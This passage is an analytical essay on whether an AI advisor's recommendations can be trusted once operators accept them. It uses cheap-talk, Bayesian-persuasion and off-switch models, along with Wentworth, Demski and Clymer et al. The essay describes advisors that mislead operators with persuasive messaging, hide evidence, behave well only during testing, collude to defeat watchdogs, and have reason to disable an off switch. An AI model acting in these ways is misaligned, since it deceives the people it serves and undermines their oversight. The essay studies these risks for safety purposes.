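Wentworth compares such an advisor to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. The dangers of a saw are fairly obvious, but people most need a powerful AI for problems too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know what to ask. He therefore wants designers to build in the protection, as they have with saws that stop when the blade touches skin, so that safety doesn't depend on every user asking the right questions every time.

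Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that nothing, including a knife, is inherently safe. The scenario does not refute the usual argument for tools, which is that they would not work against their users. He added that accident rates seem to have fallen over the last few centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technologies, and thought it reasonable to rely on people for some aspects of safety in the short term. Shah is right that a careless advisor poses a different problem from a deceptive one. But people learn from accidents only if they can recover from them. As *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* points out, sharing information is irreversible, so stopping points would not help once the design was online.

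Another commenter described how a model that imitates human writing might omit the danger. Suppose 99% of the people who invented such a reactor would see that it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while 1% would miss this and publish. A model asked to continue an article about how to build the reactor would write what someone in the 1% would have written.

Operators could try to list the dangers in advance. A contributor to the online discussion *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* showed how long that list might get for a fusion reactor. Someone who remembered radiation might still forget toxic chemicals, waste heat, magnets that disrupt electronics, or escaped nanobots. The reply was to give the AI smaller tasks, such as building one auxiliary power system, and have people check each one. This makes faulty parts easier to catch, but it is less useful against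 dangers that come from the whole design, because the finished reactor could still become a bomb even if every component passed inspection.

Operators might instead ask a general question, such as whether they will be happy with the results. Buck, a commenter on Wentworth's later post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), suggested this. Wentworth answered that the question still allows effects that people would be unhappy about if they noticed them, but never will notice. He also argued that nobody knows how to train an AI to answer such a question from its own knowledge of the world. Another commenter explained that training an AI to build things is easier because a sensor or a test run can show whether a device works, but not whether people will be happy with the outcome.

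Another suggestion was to train an AI to criticise plans and reward it for convincing people that they would be unhappy with the results. Such a critic might well have mentioned the bomb. The commenter who suggested this recognised that the critic might also turn people against good plans, but thought this was a hard problem that researchers might be able to solve.

Wentworth and Buck also disagreed about whether reading an AI's reasoning would reveal the danger. Wentworth thought an AI might do great harm without ever thinking about how to deceive anybody, so its reasoning would contain nothing suspicious. Buck thought this much less likely, because people will be watching for dangerous behaviour, and an AI that escapes their notice has probably considered what they would notice. Buck's argument applies well to an advisor that scores its messages by the operators' response, since it has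 to predict that response. It does not apply to the fusion model, which only answered the question.

Another reply to the fusion scenario proposes that a system should help only when it believes the user both wants something and understands its implications. Such a system would have discussed the generator with Wentworth's inventor until he understood what the design would mean for society and approved of it. This comes close to requiring endorsement instead of acceptance. But the system must then judge when somebody has understood enough, and a long conversation gives a manipulative advisor more chances to influence the answer. The system can also explain only the consequences it has worked out, so it might never mention the bomb.

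## What can careful operators learn from an advisor with other aims?

The council that adopted Open Streets believed an attractive description. Suppose instead that the council knows exactly what the advisor values and reasons perfectly about why the advisor would choose each message. If the advisor wants to ban cars, the council would realise that it will praise the ban whether or not the ban suits the city, and would learn nothing from the praise. Such a council is hard to fool, but it may have to disregard much of what a well-informed advisor could tell it. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much such a council can still learn, mostly with human experts in mind.

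### Advice that nobody can check

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free to send, commits nobody to anything, and can't be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a model in which an expert who knows a fact sends a message to a decision maker, who then acts. In equilibrium, the expert divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the true one falls in.

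*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses the standard example, in which the fact θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decision maker chooses an action a and receives a payoff of −(θ − a)², so the best action for the decision maker is a = θ. The expert receives −(θ + b − a)², so the expert's preferred action is a = θ + b, where b is the expert's bias.

Say the council has decided to charge drivers and must set the amount. The best charge for the city lies somewhere between £0 and £15. The advisor knows what it is, but wants the council to charge 75p more. That is a twentieth of the range, so b = 1/20. If the council believed exact figures, the advisor would name £5.75 when the best charge was £5. The council would foresee this and subtract 75p, so the advisor would name £6.50, and so on. No exact figure is credible, but three vaguer messages are:

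| Message | The best charge is between | The council sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | £0 and £2 | £1 |
| "Medium" | £2 and £7 | £4.50 |
| "High" | £7 and £15 | £11 |

The boundaries between the ranges, £2 and £7, are at about 0.13 and 0.47 on the scale from 0 to 1. The advisor has no reason to lie about which range the best charge is in. If the best charge is £2, the advisor prefers £2.75, which is halfway between £1 and £4.50, so it does not mind which of those two the council sets. The advisor prefers £1 if the best charge is a little lower and £4.50 if a little higher. The same is true at £7, because £7.75 is halfway between £4.50 and £11.

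For this to work, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so by £3 here. Four ranges would need widths of more than £0, £3, £6 and £9, a total of more than £18, and only £15 is available. With a bias of £3.75 (b = 1/4), even a second range would have to be £15 wider than the first. At that bias or above, the advisor can convey nothing, and the council sets £7.50 whatever it hears.

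| How much more the advisor wants to charge | Most messages it can credibly send | Council's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5p | 10 | £0.50 |
| 75p | 3 | £1.55 |
| £1.50 | 2 | £2.18 |
| £3.75 or more | 1 | £3.75 |

These are the best results the council can get. The council could also ignore the advisor in equilibrium, since an advisor that expects to be ignored has no reason to choose its messages carefully. But Crawford and Sobel prove, under some further assumptions, that before the advisor learns the fact, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages.

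The advisor's bias makes the charge less accurate, which is worse for both the advisor and the council, but it doesn't raise the charge on average, because the council always sets the middle of the range. A credulous council that always set the charge the advisor named would do better here. It would be wrong by exactly 75p, compared with £1.55 on average for the careful council. The careful council loses information because it keeps the final decision and the advisor knows it will use that power. Blume and colleagues mention a related proof that a decision maker can gain by having an arbitrator decide according to a rule fixed in advance. Credulity does little harm only if the bias is small. If the advisor wanted £7 more than the best charge, the credulous council would be £7 out every time, and it would do better to ignore the advice.

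An unreliable channel can also help. Blume and colleagues suppose that a random message occasionally replaces the one sent. When the council hears "low", it must allow for an error, so it sets a somewhat higher charge. This is closer to what the advisor wants, which makes the advisor more willing to report that the best charge is low. With a bias of £1.50 and one error in 126 messages, the advisor can credibly send three messages instead of two, and the council's expected loss falls by only about 3%. Some noise also makes communication possible at biases between £3.75 and £7.50, where a perfect channel conveys nothing. Operators could obtain these benefits only if they knew how often errors occurred and how large the bias was.

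Operators may learn more by asking about several things at once. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) credits Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) with showing that cheap talk about several issues can convey information when talk about any one of them could not. For example, an advisor that wants the council to spend as much as possible on both buses and bridges can't credibly say that buses need more money. But if it cares equally about both, it can credibly say which needs money more.

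### Recommending good policies and some bad ones

An advisor that simply wants acceptance has less influence through cheap talk than one that wants an extra 75p, because it would recommend every policy and the council would ignore it. It can do much better if it can commit in advance to a rule for which policies it will recommend.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains this with a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to conduct and must report the result honestly to a judge. The paper's numbers can also be applied to an advisor and a city council. Suppose 30 of every 100 policies are good for the city and the council cannot tell which. It wants to accept the good ones and refuse the bad ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Without advice, it refuses every policy, because each is more likely to be bad than good, and it is right 70 times out of 100.

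The advisor wants the council to accept as many policies as possible. It commits to recommending all 30 good policies and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The council knows this rule, so it works out that a recommended policy has an even chance of being good and that accepting it is no worse than refusing.

| Advisor's rule | Policies accepted | Correct decisions by the council |
|---|---|---|
| Give no advice | 0 | 70 |
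| Recommend only the good policies | 30 | 100 |
| Recommend the good ones and three in seven bad ones | 60 | 70 |
| Recommend everything | 0 | 70 |

The council accepts 60% of the policies although it knows that 70% are bad, and it makes exactly as many correct decisions as it would have made with no advisor. The example assumes that the council accepts when it is indifferent, but the result would barely change without this assumption, because if the advisor recommended 29 bad policies instead of 30, accepting would be strictly better than refusing.

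This is a serious problem for the acceptance argument. The advisor tells no lies about its rule, and its operators accept its policies without making any errors of reasoning. Yet half of the policies they accept are ones they would not endorse, and their power to refuse has gained them nothing. In the off-switch game, the person's approval was valuable because she knew which actions were good for her. Here the advisor controls what the operators know and tells them just enough to get their consent.

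When the council refuses a policy, it can be certain that the refusal is right, because the advisor recommends every good policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that whenever the decision maker takes the action the sender likes least, she knows it is the best action for her. The advisor has no reason to leave the council in doubt about a refusal, because any chance that the policy is good would be more useful in support of a recommendation.

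The council could do better by making a commitment of its own. Suppose it pledges to accept recommendations only if at least 90% of the policies the advisor recommends are good. The advisor can then include only three bad policies with the 30 good ones, and the council is right 97 times out of 100. But the advisor might test the pledge with a rule that makes only 80% of its recommendations good. To keep its pledge, the council would have to refuse those recommendations, even though it would do better to accept them.

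### Does a known design commit an AI?

The advisor in this example benefits only because the council believes it will keep to its rule. But when the advisor sees a bad policy, it would rather recommend it, even when the rule says not to. Kamenica's survey *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019) describes several things that can hold a sender of information to a rule. US law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. A school's grading policy is public, and the school grades so many students that employers can know what its grades mean. Someone who advises many people over time may keep to a rule to protect their reputation.

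An AI advisor with fixed parameters resembles the school. Operators could test it more thoroughly than people can usually test a human expert. They could run it on thousands of past policies whose results they know, and count how many of the bad ones it recommends. If nobody changes the advisor afterwards, and new policies resemble the old ones, operators can use the count to judge how far to trust its next recommendation.

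However, engineers may have every parameter of a neural network without knowing the rule it follows, so they may be unable to predict what it will recommend. A test might also mislead them if the advisor can tell old policies from new ones, because it could then recommend only good policies during the test.

The result also depends on what the designers have fixed. Suppose they build an advisor that chooses each message to maximise the chance of acceptance, and the council knows this. The advisor's goal is fixed, but it has made no commitment about which policies to recommend. It will recommend whatever policy it is looking at, so its advice is cheap talk. The utility maximiser in the acceptance argument works this way, because it chooses each message separately. The result could be different if developers trained an advisor on thousands of cases and rewarded it for how often it was accepted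 overall by operators who watched its record. Training would then reward the advisor for its general rule for making recommendations, rather than for each message, and the rule that scored best could be the one that recommends a mix of good and bad policies.

Even a real commitment to a rule helps the operators only if the rule is the right one. If the advisor committed to recommending only good policies, the council would be right every time, but the advisor prefers the rule that gets twice as many of its recommendations accepted. A developer who wants to reassure operators therefore has to show them what the rule is and how often it fails, not just that it will stay the same.

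In the online discussion *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist new to AI safety raised the idea of applying this model to persuasive AI. One participant doubted that anyone could define the set of possible states of the world, even for a narrow question such as how much Apple's share price will rise next week. The model needs this set because the operators must assign a probability to each state before they hear any advice. The council example has only two states, good and bad, but when a plan rests on unfamiliar science, the operators may not know what the possible states are.

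An advisor can have good aims and still withhold information. Kamenica points out that Google can reduce congestion by giving drivers imprecise information about traffic, even if all of them are fully rational. If a route planner told every driver about the same empty road, that road would soon fill up. Similarly, when an advisor serves many operators, telling each one what is most useful to that operator may not be best for the group.

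### When operators can check the evidence

Careful operators are in a much stronger position if the advisor can hide facts but cannot invent them. Economists call such cases games of persuasion or verifiable disclosure, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces their study to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Under suitable conditions, the decision maker learns everything, however different the two sides' aims are.

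Suppose an independent engineer has graded a traffic policy from 1 to 5, with 5 the best and each grade equally likely. The advisor has the engineer's signed report and can show it or withhold it. It always wants the council to think as highly of the policy as possible. If the council assumed that a missing report meant an average grade of 3, an advisor with a 4 or a 5 would show the report. The council would realise this, so a missing report would now suggest a grade between 1 and 3, or 2 on average. An advisor with a 3 would then show the report too. A missing report would now mean a 1 or a 2, so an advisor with a 2 would also show it. The council can therefore infer that a missing report means a grade of 1.

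Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it would have protected the council from Open Streets. Suppose the council had announced that it would assume barriers on any street missing from the front page of a proposal. An advisor whose plan kept most streets open would say so there, in a form an engineer could check. The council would not need to trust the advisor or share any of its aims, whereas with cheap talk a large enough difference in aims makes the advisor useless.

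The argument fails if the advisor might be silent because it does not know a policy's grade. Suppose the engineer writes a report on only half of the policies, and the advisor cannot prove that no report exists. In equilibrium, the advisor hides grades of 1 and 2, and the council responds to silence by assuming an average grade of about 2.6. The council therefore overrates the bad policies, because it cannot distinguish them from policies that nobody has graded. Similarly, operators often can't tell whether an AI advisor has considered a danger and kept quiet or never considered it.

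Operators must also know which way the advisor wants to mislead them. The council assumed a low grade because it knew the advisor wanted approval. If an advisor might secretly want either a higher or a lower charge, the council cannot tell which missing fact would be the worst news. And if the default is bad enough, the council may accept even a policy with a grade of 1, so the advisor has no reason to show the report.

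The most important condition for a very capable advisor is that somebody can check what it discloses. An engineer's signature is easy to verify, but a claim that a new protein will fold in a certain way may not be. Full disclosure can also be too long to read. If an advisor supplies 40,000 pages, the council may miss the page about the barriers. In the fusion generator scenario, the user did not know to ask about bombs, so the advisor's failure to mention them could not have made him suspicious.

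### Asking a second advisor

Operators who cannot check a recommendation themselves might ask another advisor. Trager reports a theoretical result by Battaglini that decision makers can learn everything from several experts if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the council must set both the amount of the charge and the hours when it applies. One advisor wants a higher amount but has no reason to mislead the council about the hours, while another wants longer hours but has no reason to mislead it about the amount. The council can ask each advisor about the part on which their interests agree with its own. To do so, it must know both advisors' aims and find questions that separate them.

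In practice, people often combine advice more crudely, by taking something like an average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor that knows its client may also consult a personal AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The client treats each recommendation as an honest but imprecise estimate and weights it by how much she trusts the source, without considering why the advisor chose its recommendation. The advisor can predict what the assistant will recommend but not whether the client will consult it. The advisor then chooses its own recommendation to bring her final decision as close as possible to a target.

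Suppose a less careful council starts with a charge of £5 in mind, the assistant would also recommend £5, and the advisor wants £9. The council averages the figures it has. If it never consults the assistant, the advisor recommends £13, because the average of £5 and £13 is £9. If it always consults the assistant, the advisor recommends £17 instead, and the council still decides on £9, the average of £5, £5 and £17.

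The advisor has difficulty only if it does not know whether the council will ask. If there is an even chance, its best recommendation is about £14.23. The council then sets about £9.62 if it does not consult the assistant and £8.08 if it does. In general, the advisor's expected loss is

p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × (r − S)²,

where p is the chance of consultation, r is the advisor's target, S is the assistant's recommendation, and t is the weight on the assistant divided by the combined weight on the advisor and the client's own view. This is zero if p is 0 or 1. With the weights in the example, t is 0.5 and the loss is greatest when the council consults the assistant 60% of the time. Even then, the advisor typically misses its target by only about 80p.

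A second source is therefore weak protection for operators who average the advice, especially if they always use the same assistant and anyone can find out what it will recommend. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the advisor does worse if it cannot fully predict the assistant. But this does not necessarily help the client, because the advisor's target may be the correct answer. A council that knew the advisor's aims would also behave differently, since it would recognise £17 as an attempt to cancel out the assistant's advice.

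In an experiment with 69 participants on a university course, Liu and Sinchaisri tested advice that was distorted with the aim of improving people's decisions. Participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers wrote all the advice in advance but labelled it as coming from an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI". When participants saw both, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on their own first guess, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. In some rounds, the researchers set the enterprise figure as far above the true answer as the personal AI's was below it, or the reverse, so that the average of the two was exactly right. The average forecast error was 24.9 in these rounds, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise advice was unadjusted. The difference of about 5.5 had a 95% interval from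 15.4 in favour of the distorted advice to 4.5 against it, so the experiment does not establish that the distortion helped.

It also suggests that people may not bother to get a second opinion. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's figure. They got it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code but only 24.6% with a ten-character code, partly because many attempts failed. Twenty of the 69 participants never got it in these rounds, and three always did. The rounds came in a fixed order with different tasks, so the code's length may not explain the whole decline.

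### Setting advisors against each other

Operators can have one advisor criticise the other instead of averaging their recommendations. In a design that AI safety researchers call *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each gets a reward if the judge picks its answer. Suppose one system recommends Open Streets and the other argues against it. The opponent gains by directing the council to the page in the appendix where the proposal closes the city to private cars. The council then has to read only that page instead of the whole proposal.

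Debate thus makes verifiable disclosure useful to operators who do not know what to ask. If an advisor's opponent has the same information and a reason to reveal it, operators do not have to infer anything from the advisor's silence.

The judge must still be able to settle the dispute. If the two systems disagree about whether a protein will fold safely, the council is no better off unless they can reduce the disagreement to something the council can check, such as a single measurement. A false claim may also take far longer to refute than to make. Perfect reasoners would allow for this, but real judges might side with the simpler argument, and only experiments can show how often they do. Finally, debate cannot expose a danger that neither system has identified, a particular concern if both are copies of the same model.

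### Giving advisors a reason to be truthful

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) examine whether rewards and penalties could make AI advisors truthful. They think AI systems may eventually become too complex for people to assess, and that developers will then have to rely on AI advisors to judge whether other systems are safe.

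One argument is that people trust human regulators mainly because of their incentives, not their values. A regulator who makes bad decisions may be punished later, has much to lose by helping an AI take power, and is unlikely to share the AI's goals. Developers could try to reproduce these conditions for an AI advisor. They could store its parameters and memory, review its advice years later, and reward it accordingly. They could also design it so that it would lose more than it gained by colluding with other systems, and train it to have goals unrelated to those of the systems it assesses.

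Their condition for good behaviour compares expected values. Let D be the value to the system of behaving well, W the value of misbehaving successfully, C the value of misbehaving and getting caught, and q the chance of getting caught. The system has reason to behave if

D > (1 − q)W + qC.

Suppose a system cares only about a reward between 0 and 1. Developers give it 0.9 by default, up to 1 for completing its task, and 0 if they catch it misbehaving. It can gain at most 0.1 by misbehaving and would lose 0.9 if caught, so a chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. But if the system also wanted something else, worth 100 on the same scale, developers would have to catch it more than 99% of the time to deter it.

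Clymer and colleagues accept that developers may misjudge what a system wants. They rate the argument from truthful incentives as strong on practicality, because it needs no further research, but weak on the most confidence it could provide. The comparison with humans isn't entirely reassuring either. In their survey of thirty people, 17% said they would not report the misbehaviour of an AI system that threatened to make them suffer later, and two said they would break into a company's offices and help steal a drive for a powerful misaligned AI.

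One of their designs for keeping AI systems in check uses some systems as watchdogs. A watchdog gets a reward for convincingly showing that another system tried to do something unacceptable, and a penalty for an unjustified report. The main danger is that the watchdog and the system it monitors could both do better by cooperating. For example, two copies of an advisor that wants cars banned would have no reason to expose each other's descriptions of Open Streets. A debate between them would also be a pretence, unless each cared more about winning than about the ban.

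Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the systems unrelated goals and arranging their work so that many of them would have to cooperate to cause serious harm. Both measures make collusion harder, but developers would need a way to confirm that the goals were unrelated. The scheme also requires human evaluators who can reliably verify the watchdogs' accusations, such as a report that a policy rests on false physics.

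## Would an advisor with its operators' values recommend what they accept?

An advisor that values every outcome exactly as its operators do can still disagree with them about what to do, because a decision depends on what people expect to happen as well as on what they want. Designers would still have less need for rewards, penalties and watchdogs if they could build such an advisor.

Say the advisor is considering whether the city should close a main road through the centre. Closing a road sometimes speeds up traffic, because drivers who had been crowding onto it spread out over better routes, but it can also jam the surrounding streets. The advisor and the council both value faster traffic at +10, gridlock at −10 and leaving the road open at 0. The advisor has run simulations and gives the closure a 90% chance of success. The council remembers a disastrous closure in a neighbouring city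 and gives it 20%. The expected value of the closure is therefore

- by the advisor's beliefs, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8
- by the council's beliefs, 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6.

If the advisor openly proposes the closure and says no more, the council will refuse. The advisor could recommend something else, try to change the council's mind with evidence, or describe the closure in a way that gets it approved. Sharing the council's values does not determine which of these it will do.

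### Whose beliefs should the advisor use?

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), told Stuart Armstrong that an AI could learn a person's utility function, try to maximise it, and still not be perfectly aligned with that person. Armstrong challenged him to give examples, and Demski responded with the post *Policy Alignment*.

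Demski contrasts two objectives. Under *value learning*, the AI learns what people want and pursues it according to its own beliefs. Under *policy alignment*, it asks what people would want it to do, given their own beliefs. If U is the people's utility function and s stands for each way the world could turn out, the AI picks the action a with the highest value of

- value learning: the sum over s of P_AI(s | a) × U(s)
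- policy alignment: the sum over s of P_people(s | a) × U(s).

The only difference is whose probabilities go into the sum. In the road example, value learning gives 8 and policy alignment gives −6.

Demski describes a similar case where an AI expects a plan to do a great deal of good, people expect it to do harm, and nobody has time to test who is right. A value-learning AI that can act will carry out the plan, but a policy-aligned one will not. Demski grants that such cases might be rare. People want a say in big decisions about their future, so an AI that had learned their values might set up safeguards well before such a disagreement.

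### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

Value learning requires the AI to separate what people want from what they believe, so that it can keep their wants and replace their beliefs with its own. People's choices do not contain enough information to separate the two. The table gives three explanations of why the council refuses to close the road.

| Council's chance of success | Value of success | Value of failure | Expected value to the council | Expected value with the advisor's 90% |
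|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10 | −10 | −6 | 8 |
| 50% | +4 | −16 | −6 | 2 |
| 90% | +2.2 | −80 | −6 | −6 |

In each row, the chance of success times its value is 2, and the chance of failure times its value is −8. Only these products affect the council's choice, so it would make the same choice in all three cases. But an advisor that substitutes its own 90% chance of success will strongly favour the closure in the first case, mildly favour it in the second, and agree with the council in the third.

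Demski calls this kind of exchange between probability and value *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation*, after the two theorists who discovered it. He illustrates it with an agent that wants to maximise love and ignores all evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think it very unlikely that love isn't real, or it may not care what happens if that is true, but it will act the same way in either case.

One way to separate the council's beliefs from its values is to offer it a bet on whether the closure will succeed. This works if money is worth the same to the council whatever the outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this assumption state independence and note that the statistician Leonard Savage relied on it when he proved that choices can be split into beliefs and tastes. But the council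 might need the money more if the closure caused gridlock, and then its bets would mix belief and value as its vote does.

The advisor could also ask councillors how likely they think gridlock is. Their answers would usually help, but the advisor would have to assume something about how people's words relate to their beliefs. People's mistakes make this harder. According to Demski, Armstrong showed that one can attribute any values to a person by assuming the right kind of irrationality. Armstrong still hoped that background knowledge about people would make it possible to infer their values.

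A policy-aligned advisor avoids the first problem because it needs only the −6, which is the same in every row. But it still has to work out which of the council's choices are mistakes.

### Should the advisor explain, persuade or drop the plan?

If the advisor and the council disagree only because the advisor has seen more evidence, the obvious solution is for the advisor to explain that evidence. The council puts the odds that the closure will work at 1 to 4, and the advisor puts them at 9 to 1, which is 36 times higher. The council will accept the closure once it thinks success is more likely than failure, which requires evidence just over four times as likely if the closure will work as if it won't. So the advisor may need to show only part of what it knows, as long as the council can follow and check that part.

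The council should want to hear the explanation even though it expects the closure to fail. It estimates a 20% chance that the closure would work. If the explanation settled the question, the council could close the road only if the closure would work. That option has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0 for leaving the road open. A policy-aligned advisor therefore has reason to explain the plan, though it has no reason to push for it.

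A value-learning advisor might mislead the council rather than explain honestly. Suppose an honest explanation has a 30% chance of convincing the council and a misleading slogan has a 60% chance. By the advisor's beliefs, the explanation is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and the slogan 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so it sends the slogan. By the council's beliefs, the slogan is worth 0.6 × −6 = −3.6, so a policy-aligned advisor would reject it.

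The council dislikes being misled, so an advisor with the same values would dislike misleading it. But this dislike will stop the advisor only if it outweighs the slogan's advantage, which is 2.4 here and would be 240 if the closure mattered a hundred times as much. An advisor with its operators' values will therefore be most tempted to mislead them when it thinks the most is at stake, unless they object to manipulation whatever the benefits.

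Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find a similar temptation in human experts. They study an advisor who wants the same decision as the decision maker in any given situation but has a different opinion about which situation they are in. Such an advisor still discloses information strategically. Suppose the advisor's explanation has raised the council's estimate to 60%, and the advisor then finds a survey that counts somewhat against the closure. The survey lowers the advisor's own estimate from 90% to 80%, so the advisor still favours the closure. But it would lower the council's estimate from 60% to 40%, and the council would refuse. The advisor therefore gains by hiding the survey, even though both want only what is best for traffic.

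Che and Kartik nevertheless conclude that decision makers should choose an adviser who disagrees with them at least a little, because disagreement gives the adviser a reason to look for evidence. According to an earlier version, *Opinions as incentives* (2007), the adviser hopes to persuade the decision maker and also wants to avoid being suspected of hiding evidence, which may happen if the adviser presents none. When the disagreement is small, the adviser withholds very little, and the extra effort outweighs the lost information. The extra effort matters less for an AI whose designers can have it search harder.

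If an honest explanation doesn't convince the council, a policy-aligned advisor drops the closure or proposes a test, such as shutting the road for two weekends. This restraint depends on which of the council's beliefs the advisor uses to judge the plan. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that an explanation changes what people believe. If the advisor judges a plan by the beliefs people will have after its explanation, policy alignment means "alignment to a thing that I can manipulate".

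Judging by the beliefs people have now avoids this, but another commenter argued that an AI which did so might never tell people anything surprising. The council currently thinks the closure probably won't work, so by its own beliefs it would not want to be told that it will. Demski answered that he would try to write a proof that his AI could give such answers. The council can avoid most of the difficulty by judging a general rule, such as "tell us what your simulations find, and show us why", instead of the particular statement. It can approve that rule without knowing what the simulations have found.

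### The winning lottery ticket

The main objection in the comments concerned an AI that has found the winning numbers in a lottery using a very complex simulation, but cannot explain them to its owner. She would rather it did not waste her money on a ticket. The commenter thought the AI should buy the ticket anyway, because she wants to be rich and it will make her rich.

Demski answered that whether a policy-aligned AI buys a lottery ticket depends on what its owner thinks of its judgement. If she believes it is often overconfident about lotteries, she has no reason to want it to buy tickets. If she believes its confidence matches how often it is right, she will approve of a policy of buying a ticket whenever it is confident. The AI will then buy the ticket, even though she does not know whether its numbers will win.

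The owner needs little confidence in the AI to buy the ticket. If it costs £2 and the prize is £1 million, buying is worthwhile on average if she thinks such predictions come true more than once in 500,000 times. A policy-aligned AI would therefore fail to recommend the winning ticket only if she was almost certain that its prediction was wrong. The road closure is a harder case because the council would have to think the closure was more likely to succeed than to fail.

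Demski added that even if an AI's beliefs happened to be exactly right, this would give people no reason to trust it. They might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. The commenter accepted this, but would still be happy with an AI that somehow had true beliefs and the right utility function, even if it could not justify itself. However, the commenter didn't think anyone could build such an AI in practice, and generally agreed with Demski's aim for practical reasons.

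Demski's answer suits an advisor particularly well because the council can look up how often the advisor's earlier forecasts of 90% came true. A new forecast of 90% doesn't by itself show whether the advisor is well informed or deluded, but if most of the earlier ones came true, the council should raise its own estimate. The disagreement may then disappear without anyone explaining the simulations.

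### Are the operators' beliefs good enough?

It may seem perverse for an advisor to rely on people's own beliefs, since they would hardly need an advisor if those beliefs were reliable. One commenter objected that the whole point of a smarter AI is that it can achieve things its user could not foresee.

Demski thought this was partly right, but answered that a policy-aligned AI can still search through far more plans than people can and tell them which is best by their own beliefs and values. It can also use any method they trust more than their own judgment. For example, if the council trusts a certain traffic model over its own hunches, a policy-aligned advisor would use that model's forecasts because the council would want it to.

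This leaves several problems. People can trust the wrong method, as Demski acknowledged, and the AI will then use it. Their beliefs are also likely to contradict each other, so the AI must decide which ones to treat as errors. Another commenter doubted that their own probabilities contained anything an AI should learn and use uncritically, and would gladly revise them given the right answers to some philosophical questions. The AI also needs beliefs of its own to estimate what people believe, and it will go wrong if that estimate is bad. When a plan rests on science that the advisor has invented, the council may have no relevant beliefs.

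A third commenter proposed a compromise in which the AI would use its own beliefs to pursue people's values, but would ask for clarification whenever this led to a very different choice from the one they would make. An advisor could easily do this. It would recommend retiming the traffic lights without further discussion if both sets of beliefs favoured it, but would tell the council about the gap between 8 and −6 before recommending the road closure. The council could then decide whether to trust the simulations, commission a test or leave the road alone. Designers would still have to choose how large a gap should prompt a question, and the advisor could detect the gap only if its operator model was accurate.

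### When is it worth leaving the decision to the operators?

So far, the advisor has known its operators' values exactly. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a helpful AI that has to learn them. As Benavoli and colleagues explain, the AI's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them mainly from what the person does. A simple case is the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once or let a human decide.

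Suppose the robot again thinks an action has a 60% chance of being good for her, but the action is now worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and letting a perfectly reliable human decide is worth 6.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of letting her decide falls to

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

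This is more than 2 only if e is below 40%. In general, if the robot thinks an action is good with probability p, where p is above 50%, letting her decide is worthwhile only if her error rate is below 1 − p. That is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so it leaves the decision to her only if it thinks she is less likely to make a mistake.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of letting a reliable human decide | Highest error rate at which she should decide |
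|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to let her decide is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as U increases. E is an average over the robot's beliefs, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and she is good at telling better actions from worse ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

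An advisor cannot act at once, so the closest it can come to overriding its operators is to persuade them regardless of the plan's merits. If it had a message that was certain to persuade them, it would face the same choice as the robot. At 60% confidence, it would send that message to operators who erred more than 40% of the time and describe the plan plainly to the rest. If the message worked only half the time, persuasion would be worth 1 instead of 2, and the advisor would do better to leave the decision to operators who erred less than 50% of the time. So the advisor has more reason to respect the decisions of operators who are harder to manipulate.

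All this depends on what the advisor counts as an error. In the road example, it is 90% sure that the closure would work, so it thinks the council's refusal is probably a mistake. If it trusts its own beliefs, it will treat many honest disagreements as evidence that its operators are unreliable. A footnote in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives a reason against doing so. A robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack a key fact that she has, and so choose something she knows would be disastrous. The neighbouring city's experience might be such a fact.

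*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI who each know things the other does not. In this model, an AI that shares the human's goals may have reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. The AI can always defer to a rational human who knows everything relevant, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant itself. The paper also finds that information gaps can affect the AI's incentives in unexpected ways, so giving the human more information does not always make the AI more willing to defer.

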